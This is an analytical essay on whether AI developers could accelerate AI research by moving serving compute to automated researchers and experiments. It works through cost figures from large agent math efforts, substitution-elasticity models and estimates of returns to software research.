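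A developer can also run agents as a team. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a very large example. The question was whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on this and every other open Millennium Prize Problem, each with a $1 million prize. Some of the groups working on Navier–Stokes tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, while others looked for a case where it breaks down.

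Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem that leaves out viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Its staff also used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found a case of breakdown 88 hours after the effort began.

If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked for about 880,000 agent-hours. At the previous section's estimate of $2.70 to $6.80 in compute per agent-hour, that would cost between $2.4 million and $6 million. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the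 problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The 130 billion tokens they wrote for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same rate. The agents used a stronger, unreleased model, so the true cost may differ.

The effort also had advantages that extra inference alone would not provide. OpenAI was still training the model and gave the agents an improved version partway through. OpenAI had started the effort because of rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems, which gave it a reason to think such problems were within reach. The rumours traced back to work on related equations by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI says it didn't look at their data, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use helped improve its models.

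### Why each gain costs a multiple

Suppose a developer has 30 problems. On ten of them, the model has a one in ten chance of success per attempt, on another ten it has one in a hundred, and on the last ten it has one in a thousand. Ten attempts at each problem would solve about 8 of the 30 on average. A hundred attempts would solve about 17, and a thousand would solve about 26. Each tenfold increase in spending solves about nine more problems, so the returns follow the logarithm of compute:

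S = a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(C)

Here S is the number of problems solved, C is the amount spent, a is a constant, and b is the number of additional problems solved with each tenfold increase in spending. The formula holds only while the problems are spread fairly evenly across levels of difficulty. Further spending achieves nothing if the model has no chance of solving any of the remaining problems.

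Longer reasoning often has similar returns. In a chart OpenAI published when it introduced o1 in 2024, the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by roughly the same amount each time the compute per answer doubled.

### What larger budgets bought

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. It reports failures as well as successes. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem and must stop after $300 or 72 hours.

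A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. At $300 per problem, Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solutions and the total cost to more than $220,000. The three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each, nearly seven times as much as each of the first two.

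Nearly all of this money was spent on failed attempts. Astra's 14 successful attempts, including several repeat solutions of the same problem, cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the overall spending. The most expensive of them cost $1,384. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none of them. It could apparently solve a few of these problems for hundreds of dollars, but could not solve most of them even for thousands.

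A better model then made much faster progress. By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. OpenAI had solved many of them at once earlier that month, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model.

Those manuscripts took surprisingly little compute. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 families. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or the equivalent. OpenAI made exceptions for a few, including a result on the Riemann zeta function. The number of families is about 9% of the number of problems, but that isn't an exact success rate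 because a family can include several related results.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had also reported cheap solutions to problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. The company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) points out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it failed on nine problems for every one it solved, each solution cost about $20,000 with the failures included.

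### What a day of the fleet would buy

If half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to serving customers, that is about $68 million a day. This would pay for about 300 campaigns a day like the $220,000 one on the Erdős problems. But the $220,000 figure is based on public prices. If the compute cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which is Anthropic's ratio, a day's budget would cover about 2,000 campaigns.

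Running all of them on the same 68 problems would achieve much less than you might expect from those numbers. Astra solved five problems instead of two when spending rose elevenfold, which implies about three more solutions for each tenfold increase. The table extends that trend, using public prices.

| Spending on the 68 problems | Total cost | Projected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign by Adamczewski and Bloom | $220,000 | 5 (actual) |
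| One day of the fleet | $68 million | about 12 |
| One month | $2 billion | about 17 |
| Three months | $6 billion | about 18 |

The first day would add seven solutions, and the remaining 29 days of the month would add only about five more. Using the developer's own costs instead of public prices would add just two or three solutions to each projection.

Two data points are a very weak basis for a trend, especially when one comes from attempts with varying budgets and set-ups. The true returns could be lower, given Astra's 172 failures. They could also be higher, as the Navier–Stokes result suggests, because a team of thousands of agents may succeed where the same number of separate attempts would not. Even so, Astra would need about a month of this budget to reach the 17 solutions that people and AI systems had found by late October. A developer with a much better model in training might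 gain more by finishing it than by giving the old one more time.

A developer could also spread its fleet over many different problems. The number solved would then grow roughly in proportion to spending, as long as there were enough worthwhile problems of similar difficulty. Those might run out quickly. Giving three hours of Pro thinking to each of 4,000 problems would take 12,000 hours. Even if each hour used as much compute as running ten ordinary agents for an hour, the total would be only about 20 minutes of compute for a fleet able to run 400,000 agents. The developer would then need new problems, harder ones, or a use for the answers.

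These tests don't measure the ability to find good problems, which is also a research skill. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the right intermediate claims harder than proving them. People also disagree about how original the solutions are. Scientific American attributes Astra's solution to the soficity problem, a question in group theory, to great patience in fitting known ideas together. The solution's key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Such patience could still be very useful in AI research, where many improvements come from combining existing methods.

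### Which answers a computer can check

Making thousands of attempts helps only if the developer can find the correct ones. Suppose each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a right answer, and one wrong answer in 1,000 passes the developer's check. Only about 9% of the accepted answers would be right. More attempts would produce more right answers, but that percentage would stay the same.

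| Problem | How to check an answer | Main cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical conjecture | Verify a Lean proof | Writing the proof in Lean |
| Faster code for a chip | Run it, time it and compare its outputs | Minutes on a few chips |
| Software security flaw | Try the attack in a sandbox | Setting up a realistic test system |
| New training method | Train models with and without it | Hours to weeks on many chips |
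| Explanation of a model's behaviour | Expert judgement and further tests | Researchers' time |

Checking a finished Lean proof is easy, but writing one can be harder than solving the problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an AI's 18-page proof about distances between points, which became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem not yet in Lean's library. A model might therefore have found a correct argument for some of the conjectures it failed to prove in Lean. For Navier–Stokes, Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

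People have to check results that lack formal proofs. In the second round of First Proof, a test using mathematicians' own unpublished results, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another 14. Even when a result is formally verified, experts must still judge whether it matters, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

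Some problems in AI research, such as speeding up the code that trains or serves models, have solutions that are easy to check. Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for cryptographic weaknesses, and a developer could look for flaws in its own security the same way. Extra reasoning would help less with new training methods, because testing them also takes chips for experiments.

### Turning a burst into a lasting gain

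A developer that borrows its serving fleet for a month could keep some of the benefit after its customers return by using the month to generate long solutions, check them, and train a model on those that pass. The trained model may then solve similar problems with less reasoning. If it could do for $30 what used to cost $300, every later research budget would go ten times as far on those problems. On the Erdős trend, that would add about three solutions at any level of spending.

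AlphaGo Zero improved this way, and language models can learn from long reasoning too. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 answers, most of which came from its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. But the smaller models still reasoned at length before answering, so this is better evidence that a model can pass on its skill to another than that a model can learn to answer quickly.

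OpenAI's unreleased model also improved quickly, resolving more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI hasn't said how much of that improvement came from training on long solutions.

The hardest problems may contribute least to this kind of training, because the model learns mainly from attempts that succeed. A fleet of 400,000 agents running at the Navier–Stokes group's average speed, about 41 tokens per second each, would write 1.4 trillion tokens a day. If the fleet worked on problems as hard as the Erdős set, most of that text would come from failed attempts. Repeated successes on the same problem also add less, because some use the same argument. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture contained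 three distinct arguments, and that its two disproofs of another were essentially the same. A developer would probably gain more from training on a wide range of problems that its model solves occasionally.

Training on checked solutions could also improve a model's mathematics more than its AI research. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave Astra a record score of 170 on its mathematics index but only 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. To improve at choosing experiments or interpreting ambiguous results, a model would need training examples of those skills, and a developer can't check those examples as easily as a proof.

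## How much faster would research go?

Turning the serving fleet over to research would probably make research between 1.2 and 4 times as fast for as long as the switch lasted. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Much of the spread comes from the choice of baseline, because the same chips would be a huge addition to the compute that runs automated researchers but a modest addition to a developer's total R&D compute.

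### Researchers and experiments

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that gives the amount of research done from the inputs used. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use two inputs: research labour (L), which can come from people or AI systems, and the compute available for experiments (C). Research effort, R, is then

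R = [γC<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes C<sup>γ</sup> × L<sup>1−γ</sup>.

If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements. Researchers soon run out of useful work without more experiments, so a fixed amount of experiment compute caps research, however many researchers there are. If σ is 1, there is no cap, but each doubling of labour less than doubles research. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and once the workforce is large enough, research can keep growing almost in proportion to it without more experiments.

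Dean's shares for 2026 imply that a developer could run eight times as many automated researchers by giving them its whole serving fleet. Suppose that automated researchers do all the research labour, that labour and research compute have equal weight, and that both start at 1. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, so eight times the labour with the same research compute gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8 times the research. The table also shows the result for 80 times the labour.

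| σ | Research with 8 times the labour | Research with 80 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 2.8 times | 8.9 times |
| 2 | 3.7 times | 24.7 times |

When σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 2, and the first eightfold increase gets most of the way to it. The three values of σ give fairly similar results for an eightfold increase but very different ones for an eightyfold increase. The value of σ therefore matters much more in a dispute about millions of researchers than in one about a few times the current number.

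People still do much of the work in 2026, which lowers all these figures. If automated researchers did half the labour before the switch, running eight times as many would multiply total labour by only 4.5. Research would then speed up by a factor of 1.6, 2.1 or 2.4, depending on σ.

The result also depends on the weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models technological progress in general, sets σ at 1. It gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 because labour makes up around 70% of R&D spending in US data. With that weight, eight times the labour gives 4.3 times the research.

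By contrast, Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed that the company's Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute", according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Ten to the power of 0.7 is about 5, so his guess implies a weight of about 0.7 on compute. If labour gets the remaining 0.3, eight times the labour gives only 1.9 times the research. AI developers spend unusually large sums on chips, so a high weight on compute seems more plausible for them than an average across all R&D. But Douglas was making an offhand guess about one programme.

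### Dividing the chips between both inputs

A developer could split the freed chips between experiments and automated researchers. In Dean's forecast for 2026, experiments use 6% of a leading developer's compute, automated researchers use 4% and serving customers uses 28%. If the developer divided that 28% in the same six-to-four ratio, experiments would rise to 22.8% and automated researchers to 15.2%, each 3.8 times as much as before.

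The formula has constant returns to scale, so multiplying both inputs by the same number multiplies research by that number too. Research would therefore rise 3.8-fold whatever the values of σ and γ. The table compares this with giving all the chips to one input, again with equal weights and automated researchers doing all the labour.

| Use of the freed chips | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
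| All to automated researchers | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| All to experiments | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Divided six to four | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If labour and compute are complements, dividing the chips between researchers and experiments achieves about twice as much as giving them all to researchers. If they are good substitutes, dividing the chips makes little difference. A developer unsure which is true would therefore be better off dividing them, as long as its serving chips can run the experiments.

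A gain of 3.8 times looks inconsistent with the multipliers calculated from companies' accounts, none of which exceeded 2. It is higher because Dean's researchers and experiments together use only 10% of the developer's compute. Training runs use another 40%, synthetic data 20% and monitoring 2%. If all of this counts as research input, the switch raises that input from 72% of the fleet to 100%, a gain of only about 1.4 times.

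Either baseline can be reasonable, depending on the question. The smaller one is better for asking how fast discoveries come, because experiments and researchers are what produce better methods. To turn those discoveries into better models, the developer also has to generate data and train. If it made discoveries nearly four times as fast but trained new models at the old rate, many discoveries would have to wait to be used. A developer that cared only about discoveries could get more chips by stopping its training runs, which take 40% of its compute in Dean's forecast, than by dropping its customers.

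Dean's small share for experiments may also be wrong. His best guess is that experiments used 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and training runs used 40%. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to research and experiments. The categories don't match exactly, since Dean's training runs include attempts to develop new models as well as the final run for a released one. But if experiments already use most of a developer's R&D compute, adding the serving fleet can't multiply the compute for experiments by very much.

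Serving took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If final training runs took a tenth of the other half, as Denain and Wu's estimate suggests, they used 5% of the total and other R&D used 45%. Moving all the serving compute to other R&D would raise its share to 95%, an increase of 2.1 times. If final runs are counted as part of R&D, the share rises from 50% to 100%, an increase of 2.0 times. The choice of baseline therefore makes almost no difference here, although it changed the answer from 3.8 to 1.4 with Dean's shares.

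### The penalty for working in parallel

Constant returns are probably too generous. Twice as many researchers with twice as many experiments may still do less than twice the research, because some of them will duplicate each other's work. Others will have to wait for a result before they know what to try next. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1:

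speed of research ∝ R<sup>λ</sup>

If λ is 1, there is no penalty. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort makes research about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. The table applies an illustrative λ of 0.5 to the different baselines.

| Compute counted as research input | Share before | Share after | Increase | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated researchers only (Dean, 2026) | 4% | 32% | 8 times | 2.8 times |
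| Researchers and experiments (Dean, 2026) | 10% | 38% | 3.8 times | 1.9 times |
| R&D except final training runs (OpenAI, 2025) | 45% | 95% | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Everything except serving (Dean, 2026) | 72% | 100% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

The top row would be right only if a shortage of experiments never held research back. The other rows all assume that the developer expands every input it counts by the same factor. Two people who agree on σ could still predict speed-ups of 3.8 and 1.2 for the same company, because one uses a narrow baseline without a penalty and the other uses a broad baseline with a penalty.

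A developer can avoid part of the penalty by running fewer, faster copies, since a smaller group has less work to coordinate. In Dean's hardware example, a fivefold increase in speed reduced total output only slightly. But faster copies would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

### What AI companies' spending shows about σ

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from spending data for DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with compute will buy a lot more compute per employee. σ is about 0.5 if compute per employee rises by about 5% when compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages, and about 2 if it rises by about 20%.

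When raw compute is the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. At that value, eight times the labour with the same compute would give 3.9 times the research in the example with equal weights.

Their other version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. They calculate this number by dividing research compute by the compute used for training that year. If a company's models take ten times as much compute to train and its research compute also grows tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. With this version, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

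The estimates differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The price of a given amount of computation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought far more computation per employee, which looks like substituting compute for staff. But models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as you would expect if they couldn't replace those experiments with staff.

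Both estimates rest on poor data. They use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include employees who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

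Getting that fraction wrong would matter little if the true fraction stayed constant, but could distort both estimates if the true fraction changed over time. The version with large experiments is especially vulnerable. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company always has enough for a third of one full-size experiment, so the data can't show any company cutting back on experiments as they came to need more compute. But if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the analysis should not have changed its estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. Whitfill and Wu conclude that it isn't obvious which version is correct.

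The study may also be a poor guide to a sudden switch. The companies it covered had years to hire people, buy chips and change how they worked, whereas a developer that switched its serving fleet to research would have days or weeks. Substituting one input for another is usually harder at short notice. But the study treats all labour as equal, so it can't measure what a developer would gain from researchers who think much faster than people or have better ideas.

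*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a related problem with the historical evidence. Software improved as compute grew, so estimates of the effect of research effort may include gains that came from compute. If so, a developer that added researchers without adding compute would make less progress than those estimates predict.

### Do extra copies help at all?

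Inference Magazine argues that a developer might do best to run no automated researchers, even if they were as good as its best people. A chip running an automated researcher can't run experiments, and leading researchers already have long lists of ideas they lack the compute to test. An automated researcher with equally good ideas would make the list longer and leave fewer chips for testing. On this view, automated researchers become worth running only when their ideas are better than the ones they displace.

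This is an argument against running extra copies, but it strengthens the case for diverting the chips. Inference Magazine guesses that a developer uses about 60% of its compute for customers, 30% for training the next model and 10% for experiments. Moving the customer share to experiments would give the developer seven times as much experiment compute. By Douglas's rule of thumb, research would then go nearly four times as fast, even without automated researchers.

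Anthropic's accounts suggest a much smaller gain. If the company had stopped serving customers in early 2026, its R&D compute would have grown by only about half, and by the same rule of thumb, its research would have gone about a third faster.

The argument for zero copies is also weaker if a few copies of an automated researcher can make the experiments more useful. Suppose half of a developer's experiments are useful, and it moves a tenth of its experiment compute to copies that check the designs and cancel the least promising ones. The developer gets more useful experiments than before if more than about 56% of the remaining ones are useful. The copies might achieve this without brilliant ideas, by catching bugs or noticing that someone has already tried the same thing.

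Automated researchers could also find ways to use smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well results from small models predict results for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. A fixed factor doesn't change their estimate of σ, because companies have always used small experiments. But if automated researchers improved the factor, the effect would be the same as adding compute for experiments. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, eight times the labour gave 1.8 times the research. If the extra researchers also halved the compute needed per experiment, they would produce 3.2 times the research.

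*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists other ways around a shortage of compute. Better software could let experiments use less compute, and researchers could move towards methods that need less compute or no experiments at all. The paper also gives one reason small tests can mislead. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in training runs that use a lot of compute but fairly small gains in runs that use little. Researchers who tested it only on small models might have badly underrated it.

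AI researchers disagree about how much compute limits them. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews. Some who raised it expected engineers to overcome the limit by building more, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth.

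Participants in ten interviews mentioned the choice between using compute for customers and using it for R&D, usually as a reason why companies might keep their best research models to themselves. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If that were generally true, automated researchers would be much cheaper than people, but experiments could still be a better use of the chips.

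Fifteen participants in the study by Field and colleagues distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI systems. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. This matters for the zero-copies argument because a workforce that is good only at carrying out experiments adds least when experiments are already scarce. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and sought a range of views, so their counts don't represent the whole field.

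Human work can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI systems provide more research per chip, while more capible ones reduce the share of tasks left to people. Moving a serving fleet to research is like an efficiency gain, since it adds more AI labour of the same capability. If people still had to choose the research direction or approve each large experiment, adding AI copies would eventually stop helping, however many chips were available for experiments. The model omits experiment compute, so it can't be used to predict whether that or human work would limit research first.

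Developers have not followed the advice to run zero copies. The 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's internal platform, some of which probably did other work, used a small fraction of its compute. Their use is good evidence that the best number is above zero, but weak evidence that another 300,000 would be as useful. Dean expected the share of compute for automated researchers to level off at about 6% in 2027, because a larger share would leave them with too few experiments to run.

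### Speed-ups so far

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a dramatic acceleration in AI progress as twice the normal rate of improvement in overall AI capabilities, seen or expected, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause. The normal rate means both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Faster progress that came only from extra compute wouldn't count, so not every gain from moving customer-serving compute to research would meet the definition.

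According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. In its example of a normal year, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. Research on algorithms would therefore have to go three times as fast to double the overall rate.

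By the same arithmetic, a reallocation would speed up overall progress less than it speeds up research on algorithms. If research on algorithms went 1.4 times as fast while compute kept growing at its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast. If research went 3.8 times as fast, overall progress would be 2.4 times as fast.

Anthropic had not identified any of its current models as having crossed the threshold by November 2026, though it was still evaluating the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Its warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition is based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was selling shares when it made this forecast, although it presented the possibility as a safety risk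 as well as an opportunity.

Some measures of activity inside Anthropic have grown much faster than that. Infobae reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. From July through September, the code added per engineer each day averaged more than 45 times the 2024 figure.

If 45 times the code meant 45 times the research labour, the formula with equal weights and fixed compute would predict 6.7 times the research at a σ of 1, and nearly 15 times at a σ of 2. Anthropic would almost certainly have noticed either increase. At a σ of 0.5, the formula predicts slightly less than twice the research, which is below the threefold increase in the policy's example. The figures therefore fit a low σ, but they also fit the simpler explanation that lines of code are a bad measure of research labour. Douglas described research as mostly working out why ideas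 fail, rather than producing thousands of lines of code.

Individual research results give a more direct measure, but they are hard to combine into an overall estimate. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. That could save a lot of money on a very large training run, but a developer would need about 70 improvements of that size to halve its training time.

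METR has compared agents with people on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. Inference Magazine reports that two models from 2024 outperformed human experts when each had two hours. With more time, the people kept improving while the models levelled off. One model also wrote code for a chip that ran faster than any of the human experts' code. Current models can work productively for far longer, so the 2024 limit is out of date. Even a much better score on such tasks would be weak evidence about large experiments, because the tasks are small enough to finish without waiting days for a training run.

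A developer might not know right away how much reallocating compute had helped. Anthropic told investors that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly, and that the data it uses to judge the pace arrive late. If it diverted its serving fleet to research for three months, it might have to decide whether to continue before it could tell whether research was going 1.2 times or three times as fast.

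## Would the gain be a single step or a lasting acceleration?

Ending all customer service would give a developer a single step up in research compute, worth about three to six months of ordinary growth. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in software made the next one come sooner. That effect is probably too weak at present to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger, and more research compute would do little to strengthen it. Losing customers could also slow progress later, because they pay for new chips and provide feedback that models learn from.

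### The step in months of growth

A change of level makes something larger once, while a change of growth rate makes it grow faster from then on. When a developer stops serving customers, it changes the level of its R&D compute, multiplying it by M, the internal-compute multiplier 1/(1 − s). If its compute normally grows g-fold a year, ordinary growth would produce the same increase in

months = 12 × ln(M) / ln(g)

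where ln is the natural logarithm. For OpenAI in 2025, M was about 2 and g about 4, which gives six months. An M of 1.4, close to Anthropic's in early 2026, gives about three months at the same growth rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite growth of 3.3-fold a year for the world's AI chips and four- to fivefold for training compute. At those rates, doubling R&D compute is worth between five and seven months.

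The step is smaller relative to overall AI progress, because algorithms improve too. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple. At that rate, doubling compute would equal less than four months of combined progress, even if all the extra compute went into training.

The developer can't repeat the step. Once it has stopped all service, s is zero and M is 1, so it has no customer-serving compute left to move to research. If its fleet keeps growing fourfold a year, it stays six months ahead of where it would have been, but the lead doesn't grow. If it resumes service after three months, it loses the extra compute but keeps whatever its researchers discovered.

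### How software could feed back on itself

A lasting acceleration would have to come from those discoveries. Suppose AI systems do all of a developer's research on a fixed number of chips, and they find an algorithm that halves the compute each copy needs. The same chips can then run twice as many copies or let each one think for longer. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement, but the easiest improvements usually come first, so the next one takes more work.

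Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. To double efficiency, total research must grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so each doubling lasts 2<sup>1/r</sup>/2 times as long as the last.

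With r at 0.5, each round needs four times as much research as the one before, so it takes twice as long even though the workforce has doubled. With r at 2, each round needs only 1.41 times as much research, so the doubled workforce finishes it in 0.71 times the time. In the table, the first round takes six months in every case.

| r | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total months |
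|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 186 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12 | 44 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 |

Five rounds make the software 32 times as efficient. Improvements continue but slow down when r is below 1, while the rounds get shorter when r is above 1. At an r of 2, an infinite number of rounds would mathematically fit into 21 months, so something else would have to stop the process before then.

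Training time is one candidate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that frontier training runs can take three months or more, which is as long as the whole third round at an r of 2. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much improvement that could produce.

Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. If a piece of code already runs at half the greatest possible speed, its speed can double only once. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of development than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that stalls. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double.

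### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and staff growth at frontier developers at about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms gives an r of 1.07. The table compares this with other estimates the paper collects. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the first two, Forethought the third, and Ege Erdil and colleagues the chess estimate.

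| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else limited progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. In the simple model above, a tenfold speedup takes 19 months at an r of 1.9 and about four years at 1.2. At 1.2, it would take 18 months only if the first doubling took about two months instead of six.

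In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an explosion also requires AI systems to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, which draw each uncertain input from a range of published values. According to the paper, this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast it improves matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

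Forethought also estimates the odds that progress would keep accelerating once AI had automated the relevant research. It gives about 50% for feedback through software alone, 65% for feedback through better chip designs, and 80% for feedback through producing more chips. Turning a serving fleet over to research would directly help only the software feedback.

The economy provides another source of feedback, because higher output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of feedback. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in the model. The simulated economy still buys and uses AI, so the result is a poor guide to a company that has stopped serving its customers.

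### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the gain in AI capability from better algorithms, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. If the product is above 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration.

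They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For each doubling of efficiency to produce the next, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

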